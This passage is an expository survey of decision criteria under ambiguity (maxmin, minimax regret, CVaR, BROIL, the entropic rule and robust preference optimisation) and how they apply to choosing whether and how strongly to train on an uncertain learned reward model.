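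A person could instead stick to the original plan, but then money already spent affects the bet. Suppose yellow loses unless the person pays a fee to make it a winning colour. If the fee is $30, a person following maxmin pays it and also bets on black. If the fee is $35, the person refuses to pay and bets on red. If the ball then turns out not to be yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both cases, apart from the $30 already spent, yet the person bets on black in the first case and on red in the second.

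The same conflict can arise for a learned reward. Suppose a developer is confident that p is 0.15, which makes full use worth 5.5 and limited use worth 4.8. An auditor with no track record will pass or fail the reward, each with probability 1/2, and nobody knows whether a pass makes a flaw more or less likely. After either verdict, p could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30, so a developer who follows maxmin switches to limited use. The developer can predict before the audit that this switch will lower the expected value by 0.7, and would therefore accept some loss to avoid the audit.

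Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such behaviour reflects a trade-off. A theory can't combine unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, later choices that depend only on what can still happen, and a guarantee that people will carry out the plan that looked best at the start. Bayesians keep the last two by giving up the first.

Siniscalchi also denies that the urn example shows aversion to information. Learning about the yellow ball changes what the person knows, but it also means that their later preferences will determine the choice. If people could bind themselves to a plan, information could never hurt them, because they could always plan to ignore it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this argument. They think it makes sense for people to bind themselves against an opponent or an addiction, but not against their own model of the world, which they are free to change.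 Siniscalchi answers that if somebody's preferences survive careful reflection, a theorist has no standing to call those preferences irrational.

For an organisation, the inconsistency probably matters little in practice. A developer can write down before the audit what it will do after each verdict, and then hear the verdict without losing the 0.7. The objection is stronger when nobody can hold the later decision makers to that plan, for instance because another team will decide on deployment.

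In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that satisfying the axioms can itself be irrational. They describe a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. An official who picked a prior arbitrarily would satisfy the axioms but could hardly use that prior to justify the decision to bereaved parents. The alternatives they see are to follow a default unless there is good reason to depart from it, or to use a cautious rule such as maxmin. They admit that the first favours the status quo and that the second violates the sure-thing principle, and they conclude that some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

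Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing theories don't show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Nehring holds that people facing ambiguity should look for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity as such, and that what counts as robust can legitimately depend on the context. This view is easier to reconcile with minimax regret, whose choices depend on the menu. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique doesn't cover minimax regret or Bewley's rule.

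Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's choices is their most relevant point for learned rewards. Outside the laboratory, people who offer a bet often know more than the person they offer it to, or can influence the odds. Avoiding unknown odds is then a sensible habit, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people misapply it to an urn that nobody is manipulating. So they accept caution when something works against the decision maker. Whether this is true of a learned reward depends on how the developer uses it, and a good comparison is a decision where nothing works against the decision maker.

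### Choosing a treatment from trial data

Suppose a health authority has the results of a randomised trial and must decide whether to give a new treatment to a population. Since a 2004 paper by Manski, econometricians have analysed this as a statistical decision in Wald's sense. If the treatment changes the average outcome by τ and the authority treats a share δ of the population, the regret is

τ(1 − δ) if τ is positive, and |τ|δ if τ is negative.

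The authority chooses δ based on the trial's result, which varies by chance. For each possible τ, Manski's criterion averages the regret over all possible results. It then judges the authority's rule by the largest of these averages. In a review of this literature, *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) suggests thinking of this largest average as a compensation bill, the most the authority could expect to owe if it had to compensate everyone it assigned to the wrong treatment.

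The simplest rule is the empirical success rule, which gives everyone whichever treatment had the better average outcome in the trial. If the estimated effect has a normal error with standard error s, the rule's expected regret is the size of the true effect, |τ|, times the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign. Expected regret is low for tiny effects because mistakes do little harm, and for large effects because mistakes are rare. It is highest when |τ| is about 0.75s, where it equals 0.17s.

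The authority can therefore make the worst case as small as it likes by running a larger trial. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, note that in large samples the empirical success rule is optimal under both the Bayes criterion and minimax regret. If enough data would show which treatment is better, the choice between average-case and worst-case criteria stops mattering as the sample grows.

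### When the trial can't settle the question

Trials often enrol volunteers, who may respond differently from everyone else. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, discuss Stoye's simple model of this. The trial estimates the effect μ on its participants, and the effect on the target population lies between μ − k and μ + k. A larger trial reduces the error in the estimate of μ but doesn't reduce k.

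The first case is a trial so large that μ is known exactly, with an effect on the target population between −2 and 3, as in the earlier example of a decision that depended on the prior. The largest possible regret is 2 if the authority treats everyone and 3 if it treats nobody. Treating 60% at random reduces the largest regret to 1.2, because the authority loses 2 × 0.6 if the effect is −2 and 3 × 0.4 if it is 3. In general, if the lower limit L is negative and the upper limit U is positive, the share to treat that minimises the largest regret is U/(U − L).

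Sampling error complicates this. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) solves a class of problems that includes Stoye's. In the simple model, the empirical success rule remains optimal while k is below √(π/2) (about 1.25) standard errors. Above that, the best rules treat only part of the population for some estimates.

To see why, let the standard error be 1 and k be 3. Suppose the effect is −0.65 in the trial but 2.35 in the target population. The empirical success rule withholds the treatment about 74% of the time, for an expected regret of 1.74. Responding less sharply to the sign of the estimate lowers this regret. One optimal rule treats nobody if the estimate is below −2.99, everyone if it is above 2.99, and a share that rises linearly in between. After an estimate of 1, it treats 67% of the population. Its largest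 expected regret is 1.5.

Because the threshold is a multiple of the standard error, a larger trial lowers it and makes partial treatment more likely to be optimal. In a small trial, the estimate varies so much by chance that acting on its sign already randomizes the treatment choice. A large trial removes that randomness, so the authority has to randomize deliberately to protect itself against k.

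Montiel Olea and colleagues find that once k is large enough, there are infinitely many optimal rules, all with the same worst-case regret. With k = 3 and an estimate of 3, for example, the straight-line rule treats everyone, while another optimal rule treats 92% of the population. They recommend the straight-line rule because it prescribes partial treatment over the narrowest range of estimates, and policymakers may find partial treatment hard to carry out.

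Minimax regret can also ignore good evidence. One of their examples has two studies from other countries and assumes that effects differ by at most 2.5 for each unit of distance, which measures how much the countries' characteristics differ. The first study is at a distance of 7.5 and has a standard error of 3.9. The second is slightly further away, at 7.9, but much more precise, with a standard error of 2.4. The optimal rules they derive use only the first study. Its true effect can differ from the target country's by at most 18.75, compared with 19.75 for the second. In the worst case both studies' true effects are zero, so the second study rules out no effect that the first allows. Most people would give both studies some weight, as would a Bayesian with almost any reasonable prior.

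The other standard criteria do worse. Maximin value again keeps the status quo whatever the data show. Admissibility ordinarily rules out dominated procedures, but here it rules out nothing. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every decision rule is admissible, even one that treats people only when the trial results are bad. Their proof considers trial effects that leave the sign of the target effect open. For these effects, a rival rule could be at least as good under both signs only if it treated the same share of people on average. If that holds over a whole region of possible trial effects, the two rules must be practically identical. The theorem requires a technical condition on the sampling errors, which normally distributed errors meet. A developer facing this kind of uncertainty therefore can't defend a procedure on the grounds that no other procedure dominates it.

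### Averaging over one part, taking the worst case over the other

The data can determine μ but not the gap between μ and the target effect, which suggests handling the two differently. Christensen and colleagues average over the quantities the data can determine, using a posterior or a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data), and take the worst case over the rest. For each plausible set of true trial effects, they compute the largest possible gain from treating and subtract the largest possible loss. They then average these differences and treat everyone if the average is zero or more. Otherwise they treat no one, since they don't allow partial treatment.

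The quicker method of inserting the best estimates and checking the sign once can give the wrong answer. Suppose two studies each put an upper limit on the gain from a treatment. The limits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so the estimate of each is 2. The largest possible loss is 1.8. Inserting the estimates gives 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, which favours treatment. But only the lower of the two limits matters, and it is 1 in three cases out of four and 3 in the fourth, so it averages 1.5. The correct difference is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the authority should not treat.

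Christensen and colleagues applied both methods to 14 trials of job-training programmes to ask whether to offer one to young people in Germany, and the methods disagreed for some groups. The application also shows how fragile the assumed limits can be. An earlier analysis had assumed that effects in different populations differ by at most 0.025 per unit of distance. Christensen and colleagues had to raise this to 0.25 because, under the smaller figure, the trials' limits contradicted one another and no effect size could satisfy them all.

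Statisticians call such methods robust Bayes when they use a set of priors, with one agreed prior for what the data can settle and many for the rest. Suppose a reward has a detectable flaw with prior probability 1/2 and, independently, an undetectable flaw with a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.1. As before, a detectable flaw fails each test with probability 0.1, and the flawed column applies if either flaw is present. Under maxmin, full use becomes the best choice after 22 clean tests, compared with 15 when undetectable flaws are impossible. If the upper limit on the probability of an undetectable flaw is 2/11 or more, no number of clean tests is enough. This approach seems fair because it uses testing for the flaws that tests can find and limits the remaining argument to where that upper limit should be set.

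The timing problem also arises for robust Bayes rules. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues compare choosing a complete plan before the data arrive with updating every prior and choosing afterwards. The two approaches always agree when there is a single prior, but generally differ when there is a set of priors. For example, suppose μ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the estimate has a standard error of 1, and the target effect lies within 3 of μ. One of the best plans made in advance treats 74% of the population after a positive estimate and 26% after a negative one. An authority that waits for the estimate and then minimises the largest expected regret treats 67% and 33% respectively. Judged before the estimate arrives, waiting raises the largest expected regret from 1.33 to 1.54.

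The difference comes from when the imaginary adversary chooses the target effect. Before the trial, the adversary must pick one target effect for each value of μ, whatever the estimate turns out to be. After the trial, the adversary can tailor the target effect to the estimate, which gives the authority more reason to hedge. Partial treatment can therefore be the best choice even once the estimate is known.

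### Squaring the regret

Partial treatment can make sense without any ambiguity. Kitagawa and colleagues consider a trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and no treatment as 0. The empirical success rule treats everyone, but it would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. They therefore minimise mean squared regret, which equals the square of the mean regret plus the variance of regret, and so penalises rules that occasionally go badly wrong. Their minimax rule treats 54% of the population in this trial, and would treat 46% if one success had been a failure.

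They illustrate the drawback with a treatment whose true effect is 1 and a single observation with a standard deviation of 1. The empirical success rule has a mean regret of 0.16, but a 16% chance of the largest possible regret, 1. Their rule has a higher mean regret, 0.21, but only a 1.4% chance of a regret above 0.95.

Squaring regret greatly changes when each row of the developer's table is best. If the developer must pick one of the three rows, full use minimises mean squared regret only when p is below about 4%, instead of 18%. Limited use is then best until p reaches about 95%, instead of 75%. The thresholds move because a regret of 20 now counts 25 times as much as a regret of 4. A developer who thinks the table already records correctly how bad large losses are has no reason to square regret.

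### Guarantees before and after the data

All the worst-case figures for treatment rules describe a procedure before anyone has seen the data. Opocher's review stresses that a minimax regret guarantee covers the procedure for producing a recommendation, not the recommendation based on a particular sample. Regret in these guarantees is an average over all the samples the trial could have produced, while the authority has only one.

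If the reward is flawed, expected regret can be much higher after a clean record than before testing. The plan from the developer's table with 20 tests chooses full use 61% of the time after a clean record and limited use otherwise. Its largest expected regret before testing is 1.57, but if a flawed reward produces a clean record, the expected regret rises to 12.9. The 1.57 bound is still correct, because a flawed reward had only a 12% chance of passing every test, and 12% of 12.9 is about 1.57. However, a developer who has seen a clean record can't claim that expected regret is at most 1.57 whether or not the reward is flawed. To say how much danger remains, they need the probability that the reward is flawed given the clean record, which requires a prior or a set of priors.

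The data can also make a guarantee too pessimistic. The worst case is often an extreme state of the world, and the results may show that this state is practically impossible. Opocher suggests recomputing the worst case over the states that remain possible, which would combine minimax and Bayesian thinking. The timing problem then recurs, because the recomputed rule may contradict the plan that had the guarantee.

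A guarantee for the procedure is still valuable to an organisation that will use the procedure many times. If a laboratory accepts or rejects hundreds of reward models, its average regret will stay near or below the guaranteed figure, provided the assumptions hold each time. Users of one deployed system, however, care about the particular reward used to train it.

### What changes with a learned reward

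Some of this theory applies easily to learned rewards. A developer can give a new policy to a share of users, just as an authority can treat a share of a population. The distinction between what data can and can't determine also applies, since human judgements only partially identify the true reward.

The assumed limits on what the data can't settle are harder to transfer to language models. Economists often assume that similar populations have similar treatment effects. The counterpart would be that similar answers have similar true rewards. But changing one word can turn a correct medical dose into a dangerous one, so limits based on similar wording would have to be very loose. Even in the job-training example, the assumed limit was wrong by up to a factor of ten, and the researchers could tell only because the trials contradicted one another.

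Opocher notes that standard treatment-choice theory also assumes that the people in the trial come from the population the policy will affect. Stoye's model relaxes this by allowing a gap of k, but k doesn't depend on what the authority decides. For a learned reward, the developer's decision changes the gap, because stronger optimisation moves the new policy further from the answers people judged.

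The most important difference between a drug trial and training on a learned reward is that training can exploit the reward's errors. A drug's manufacturer fixes its composition before the trial, so errors in the trial can't influence which drug is tested. When a developer trains a policy on a learned reward, the reward's errors help determine what the policy becomes. Applying the empirical success rule to a learned reward would mean picking the highest-scoring answer, which would tend to favour answers whose scores are too high, a problem known as the optimiser's curse.

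The errors then have a known direction. The models of treatment choice described above handle positive and negative gaps alike, so their rules treat half the population on average when the trial effect is zero. Suppose a new policy is judged to be 1 point better than the current system, and this figure could be off by 3 points either way. The true gain lies between −2 and 4, and minimax regret assigns the new policy to two thirds of users. If optimisation means that the figure can only be too high, the true gain lies between −2 and 1, and the share falls to one third.

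Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept caution in this sort of situation. A search for high scores shifts the odds against the developer, even though the optimiser isn't trying to mislead anyone. By their standard, a developer can be cautious about an optimised policy because of how it was produced, without having a taste for avoiding ambiguity. This caution should also grow with the strength of the optimisation. For example, a developer could give separate ranges for the probability that a flaw will show up in use, with an upper limit of 0.10 under limited use and 0.30 under full use. Maxmin would then value limited use at 5.2 and full use at 1.0.

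Developers can restore most of the conditions of a treatment trial by finishing training and then asking new people to compare the frozen policy's answers with the current system's. The theory of treatment choice then applies, with k standing for the difference between what the judges prefer and what the people affected would want. That difference may have grown during training if the policy learned to produce answers that people overrate. If the developer then trains on the new judgements, the next version needs a new trial.

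## Criteria between the average and the worst case

Suppose a developer's posterior probability of a flaw is 5%. Full use then has an expected value of 8.5 and limited use 5.6, so the developer would choose full use under the Bayes criterion. Under maximin value, which ignores the 5%, the developer would keep the current system. Many developers would want a less extreme criterion than either. They could keep the posterior but give extra weight to its bad outcomes. They could also imagine an adversary who distorts the posterior, or the preference data behind it, and either penalise the distortion or limit it.

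### Averaging over the worst cases

A percentile criterion judges each option by the value it will reach or exceed with, say, 90% probability. Bankers call this number value at risk. In the developer's table it is 10 for full use and 6 for limited use, because a flaw has a probability of only 5%. The answer would be the same if a flawed reward caused a loss of 2,000 units instead of 20. At 96%, the values become −20 and −2, so the developer keeps the current system. Limited use is not the best option at any percentile. Brown and colleagues add that finding the policy with the best percentile is NP-hard when the reward is uncertain, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

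Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the developer's table, the worst 10% of cases consist of the 5% in which the reward is flawed and another 5% in which it is sound. Full use therefore has a CVaR of (−20 + 10)/2 = −5, and limited use has one of (−2 + 6)/2 = 2. Other fractions give other choices:

| Worst share of cases | Share of these with a flaw | Full use | Limited use | Keep the current system |
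|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 100% | −20.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | −5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 7.0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 100% | 5% | 8.5 | 5.6 | 0 |

Each row is the expected value computed with a higher probability of a flaw. In general, CVaR over the worst share t is the lowest average an adversary can produce by reweighting the cases without making any case more than 1/t times as probable as before. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) calls the set of allowed reweightings the risk envelope. CVaR is therefore a maxmin rule over a set of priors built around a single posterior.

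CVaR also favours hedging, which percentile criteria can count against. Suppose two policies are each worth 10, except that each has a 4% chance of being worth −20, and the two never fail together. The value that each reaches with 95% probability is 10. A half-and-half mixture is worth −5 whenever either policy fails, which is 8% of the time, so the 95% criterion values it at −5, much worse than either policy alone. CVaR over the worst 5% is −14 for each policy and −5 for the mixture, so it favours the mixture.

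A developer who adopts CVaR still needs a good posterior, arguably a better one than the plain average requires. If CVaR averages over the worst 10% of outcomes, full use is best only when the probability of a flaw is below 1.8%, and the current system is best when that probability is above 7.5%. For the plain average, the limits are 18% and 75%, so the probability can be estimated much less precisely.

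### BROIL

BROIL, the method of Brown and colleagues, maximises a weighted sum:

λ · (mean value) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of the value),

where both terms range over the posterior on rewards. At λ = 1 this is the Bayes criterion, and at λ = 0 only the tail counts. With the worst 10% of cases, full use scores 13.5λ − 5 in the developer's table and limited use scores 3.6λ + 2. Full use wins only if λ is above about 0.71.

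For planning problems, the best policy is the solution of a linear program. Take N rewards r₁, …, r_N sampled from the posterior, with weights w₁, …, w_N that add up to 1. As before, f stands for the policy's visitation frequencies, so its value under reward rᵢ is rᵢ · f. The program chooses f, a cutoff σ and a shortfall zᵢ for each reward so as to

maximise λ · Σ wᵢ(rᵢ · f) + (1 − λ) · (σ − Σ wᵢzᵢ / t),

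subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ · f and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Further linear constraints ensure that some policy could produce the frequencies f. The best σ is the value at the edge of the worst share t, and zᵢ is the amount by which the policy falls short of σ under reward i. For full use with t = 0.1, σ is 10 and the only shortfall is 30, with weight 0.05. The last bracket is then 10 − (0.05 × 30)/0.1 = −5, which is the CVaR in the table. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

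Their first test was a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state, the owner can replace parts at a roughly known cost or do nothing, which is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. They sampled 2,000 cost functions and took the worst 1% as the tail. The policy optimized for the mean never replaced parts, while the one optimized for the tail always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two before it. At intermediate values of λ, the average return was slightly lower and the tail was much better.

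In the second test, a demonstrator crossed a grid while staying on white cells and avoiding red ones. The demonstration did not show what to do in one corner, where the shortest way out led across red. Optimising the mean reward produced a policy that took the shortcut. Optimising the tail produced two different policies, depending on how Brown and colleagues measured performance. When they used the policy's value, the policy crossed a single red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a long detour would cross many of them. When they used the margin over the demonstrator, the policy avoided red altogether, because the demonstrator had never entered a red cell.

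BROIL therefore has the same problem of where to put zero. If the developer uses regret instead of value, the worst 10% of cases average a regret of 10 for full use, 4 for limited use and 10 for the current system. Limited use still does best in these cases, and BROIL now chooses full use if λ is above about 0.67. The choice between value and regret therefore makes little difference here.

In the grid, BROIL had better mean and tail performance than two older methods, one that planned for the worst reward and one that ignored risk. The comparison favoured BROIL because it scored the methods on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against. It also couldn't test whether that posterior was any good, and Brown and colleagues say that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

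### Training with a tail

The linear program needs a list of states and a known environment. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a version called PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by trial and error:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same recordings under every candidate reward, which gives the policy's estimated value under each.
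3. Find the cutoff σ by trying each of those values in turn.
4. Make actions that led to high rewards more likely, giving extra weight to the candidates under which the policy does no better than σ.

With λ = 0.8 and a 5% tail, a candidate in the tail gets six times the weight of an equally probable candidate outside it. The method needs more computation than ordinary training but no more interaction with the environment.

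In a navigation task, crossing a grey area was worth 5 points on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500 points. The robot drove straight through the area at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45 and almost entirely avoided it at low λ. At λ = 0 training became unstable, and both the mean and the tail results were worse than at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that the abrupt cutoff in step 4 is the cause, although a smoother criterion, the entropic rule described below, gave similar results.

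PG-BROIL was also tested on learning from people's preferences. A simulated robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, with only three comparisons between demonstrations to learn from. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces on average, against 1.6 for a policy trained on the mean of the same posterior and 3.4 for the best of the other methods. The mean reward was about as high for being in the white area as for collecting rubbish, so the policy trained on it had little reason to collect any. Some candidate rewards in the posterior penalised being in the white area, so a policy that also had to do well under those couldn't just stay there. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method averaged above 1.7.

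These are large gains, but the rubbish and Boxing results use the best λ, which was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ by true performance. The Boxing result also comes from only three training runs.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different use of CVaR, risk-averse RLHF, which averages over the worst fraction of a language model's answers, as scored by a single reward model. This helps against bad answers that the reward model scores low, but not against an answer it scores at 10 when the true reward is −20, because that answer is at the top of the score distribution. BROIL can help in that case, provided some candidate reward in the posterior gives the answer a low score.

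Even a tail criterion applied to the right quantity fails if the estimated distribution understates the uncertainty. In a small planning problem in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a short route crossed a hazard that rarely appeared in the training data. An agent that used CVaR with a single best estimate of the probabilities took unsafe routes while data on the hazard was scarce, whereas an agent that used CVaR with a set of distributions avoided the hazard throughout.

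### An adversary who pays

CVaR treats every case in the tail alike and caps the adversary's reweighting. An alternative is to let the adversary reweight without a cap but at a price. Hahami and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. Let P be the posterior distribution of an answer's reward r. The adversary may replace P by any distribution Q but pays β for each unit of KL divergence, so the answer's effective reward is

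the lowest value, over all Q, of (average of r under Q) + β · KL(Q ‖ P).

Lagrange's method for a minimum under a constraint, here that Q's probabilities add up to 1, gives the adversary's best choice:

Q*(r) = P(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C is the average of exp(−r/β) under P.

Low rewards gain probability and high rewards lose it. To find what this costs, take logarithms: log(Q*/P) = −r/β − log C. Averaging both sides under Q* gives

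KL(Q* ‖ P) = −(average of r under Q*)/β − log C.

Multiplying by β and adding the average of r makes the two reward terms cancel, which leaves

effective reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β) under P).

This is the entropic rule. In the developer's table, with a 5% probability of a flaw, it gives:

| | Full use | Limited use | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| β = 10 | 3.3 | 5.4 | Limited use |
| β = 100 | 8.3 | 5.6 | Full use |

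The choice changes at a β of about 14, and the current system becomes best when β is below about 0.67. At β = 10, the adversary raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to 51% for full use but only to 10% for limited use, where a flaw does less damage. Under CVaR over the worst 10% of cases, the probability of a flaw rises to 50% for both.

The developer could also give the adversary a fixed budget of KL divergence. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows that a fixed budget gives the same worst case as a penalty per unit of divergence, if the penalty makes the adversary use exactly that budget. In the developer's table, full use is best for budgets up to 0.11, limited use for budgets from 0.11 to 1.7, and the current system for larger ones.

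Hahami and colleagues also derive the opposite rule, β · log(average of exp(r/β)), which raises the score of an uncertain answer. It follows from treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averaging it over the posterior. At β = 10, the rule scores full use at 9.5, above the mean of 8.5 for that option. So the algebra alone doesn't justify caution. The developer also has to decide that errors in the reward are likely to hurt them, and the optimiser's curse is a good reason to think so.

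### Three rules for ensembles

In practice, the posterior for a large reward model often comes from an ensemble: several reward models trained separately, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues examine three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced for combining the members' scores:

- Mean aggregation uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score.
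- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus a multiple of the variance.

All three are connected to the entropic rule. As β grows, distorting the posterior becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, distortion becomes almost free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest member, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. In between, the rule expands into a series:

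effective reward = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and it is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the mean is exact for a normal distribution, because every term after the variance is zero, but it is an approximation for any other distribution.

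Suppose eight of ten members score an answer at 4 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 3, the variance is 4 and the minimum is −1.

| β | Entropic rule | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | −5.0 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives the answer a score of −5, far below the score from any member of the ensemble. No reweighting of the ten scores could produce −5, since an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The variance rule can because it treats the scores as a sample from a normal distribution, which has no lower limit. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the effect with an ensemble split the same way.

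The table also shows the variance rule erring in the other direction. At β = 1 and β = 2, its scores are too high because it leaves out the third term, which is negative here. This omission matters for rare, serious flaws. In the developer's table with β = 10, the variance rule scores full use at 6.4 and limited use at 5.4, so it selects full use where the exact rule selects limited use.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. A few members are not enough to show the shape of a distribution, and even a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. Applying the exact formula to a small ensemble also tends to overstate the effective reward. But no formula can correct for a flaw that no member detects. If each member independently had a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, all five would miss it 77% of the time,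 and the mean, the minimum and the variance rule would then all allow full use. Members trained on the same data may all miss it even more often.

The members' scores also have to be comparable. Preference comparisons don't fix a reward model's zero point, so a member whose scores were all 5 points lower than the others' would set the minimum for every answer, even if they differed in no other way. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shifts and rescales each reward model's scores on each prompt before combining them with an entropic soft minimum.

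They mainly use the entropic rule to choose among finished answers. They apply it to different people's ratings of each candidate, so the uncertainty is about who is judging as well as how good the answer is. In a test with human raters, one group supplied the ratings used to choose answers and another judged the results. Compared with picking the answer with the highest mean score, the best variant raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08, and the average over the worst 10% of prompts from 6.73 to 7.62. Most comparisons were ties on the 20% of prompts where people disagreed least, while the average gain was about one point on the 20% where they disagreed most. The best variant also chose the least controversial answer among those with nearly the best entropic value, so the entropic rule alone doesn't account for the whole improvement.

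Zou and colleagues also consider an adversary limited by a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. The result is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For the ensemble above, this is exact until the multiple reaches 2, where it equals the minimum of −1. Beyond that, it also falls below every member. Subtracting the standard deviation is more practical than subtracting the variance because the standard deviation is in the same units as the reward, so the multiple keeps its meaning if somebody rescales the scores.

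### Ambiguity in the preference data

Several methods from 2026 place the uncertainty one step earlier, in the probability that a person prefers one answer to another. Many of them train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They can do this because a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength β implies a reward for each answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, up to a constant for each prompt.

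Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, allow every preference probability to be wrong by up to ρ. Let g be the gap between two answers' implied rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the training loss is log(1 + exp(−g)) if the person prefers the first answer and log(1 + exp(g)) if they prefer the second. These two losses differ by exactly g. An adversary who moves a probability of ρ to the costlier result therefore adds ρ times the size of g, and

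worst-case loss = ordinary loss + ρ · (average size of g).

The penalty discourages strong implied preferences, which pulls the policy towards the reference policy. In a small simulation with errors of up to 0.075 in the preference probabilities, the robust method reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 but raised the loss under the ideal preferences from 0.6923 to 0.6931. It had the lower loss when the preferences used for evaluation were more than about 23% of the way from the ideal to the worst case.

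But 0.6931 is log 2, the loss from treating every comparison as a coin toss. The average gap in log probabilities between answers, relative to the reference policy, had also fallen from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the robust policy had hardly moved from the reference policy. In the developer's table, that amounts to keeping the current system. This may have been the right choice, since ordinary training had improved on a coin toss by only 0.0008. Still, it shows that this kind of robustness can easily amount to not training at all.

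Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to rankings of several answers. Their adversary may move a probability of ρ from the recorded ranking to any other. The robust loss is 1 − ρ times the ordinary loss plus ρ times the loss under the worst ranking, which is simply the reverse of the model's current order. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rankings of four answers and measured its agreement with clean rankings on a scale from −1 to 1:

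| Training rankings | Ordinary | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Wrong answer moved to first place in every ranking | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

A small ρ slightly worsened results on clean data and improved them on badly corrupted data. Doubling ρ made results on corrupted data worse than with no protection.

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that preferences come from a single reward. They train a policy to maximise the chance that its answer is preferred to a rival's, while an adversary picks the rival and the preference probabilities, within a KL budget ρ shared across all pairs of answers. They built 60 artificial problems in which one preference was so slight that a small change would reverse it. When the training and test budgets matched, the robust policy did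 better than the ordinary one on all 60. But a policy trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one on every problem when the test budget was 0.05.

On film-review continuations, the smallest training budget gave the best results even against much larger changes in preferences. On summaries, judges not used in training preferred the robust policy in five of six comparisons, with win rates from 58% to 73%, and the sixth was a tie.

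The range can also cover groups of people. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compares AI systems by how well a random choice among them does in the worst case over a set of possible preferences, such as those of different subpopulations.

These methods all handle noisy labels and changing judges better than they handle the flaw in the developer's table. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a learned lead of 10 points means that people prefer the answer 99.995% of the time. If the answer is really 20 points behind, they almost never prefer it. A preference set wide enough to include that error would need a ρ of nearly 1, and the data would then have almost no influence.

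### Who could justify the numbers

Every one of these criteria replaces the choice between average and worst case with the choice of a number.

| Number | What it means | Who could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Tail share t in CVaR | Bad cases may become up to 1/t times as probable | Statisticians, as an allowance for error in the posterior |
| λ in BROIL | One point in the tail is worth (1 − λ)/λ points of average value | The people who would bear the losses |
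| β in the entropic rule | The adversary's price, in reward points, for a unit of KL divergence | The same people, through their choices between gambles |
| ρ of Li and colleagues | The largest error in any preference probability | Whoever collects the judgements, by comparing groups of judges |
| ρ of Wu and colleagues | The probability that the adversary may move to the worst ranking | Whoever collects the rankings, by having some of them redone |
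| ρ of Ahmed and colleagues | The total KL divergence allowed across all pairs | Statisticians, from the number of comparisons, or users |

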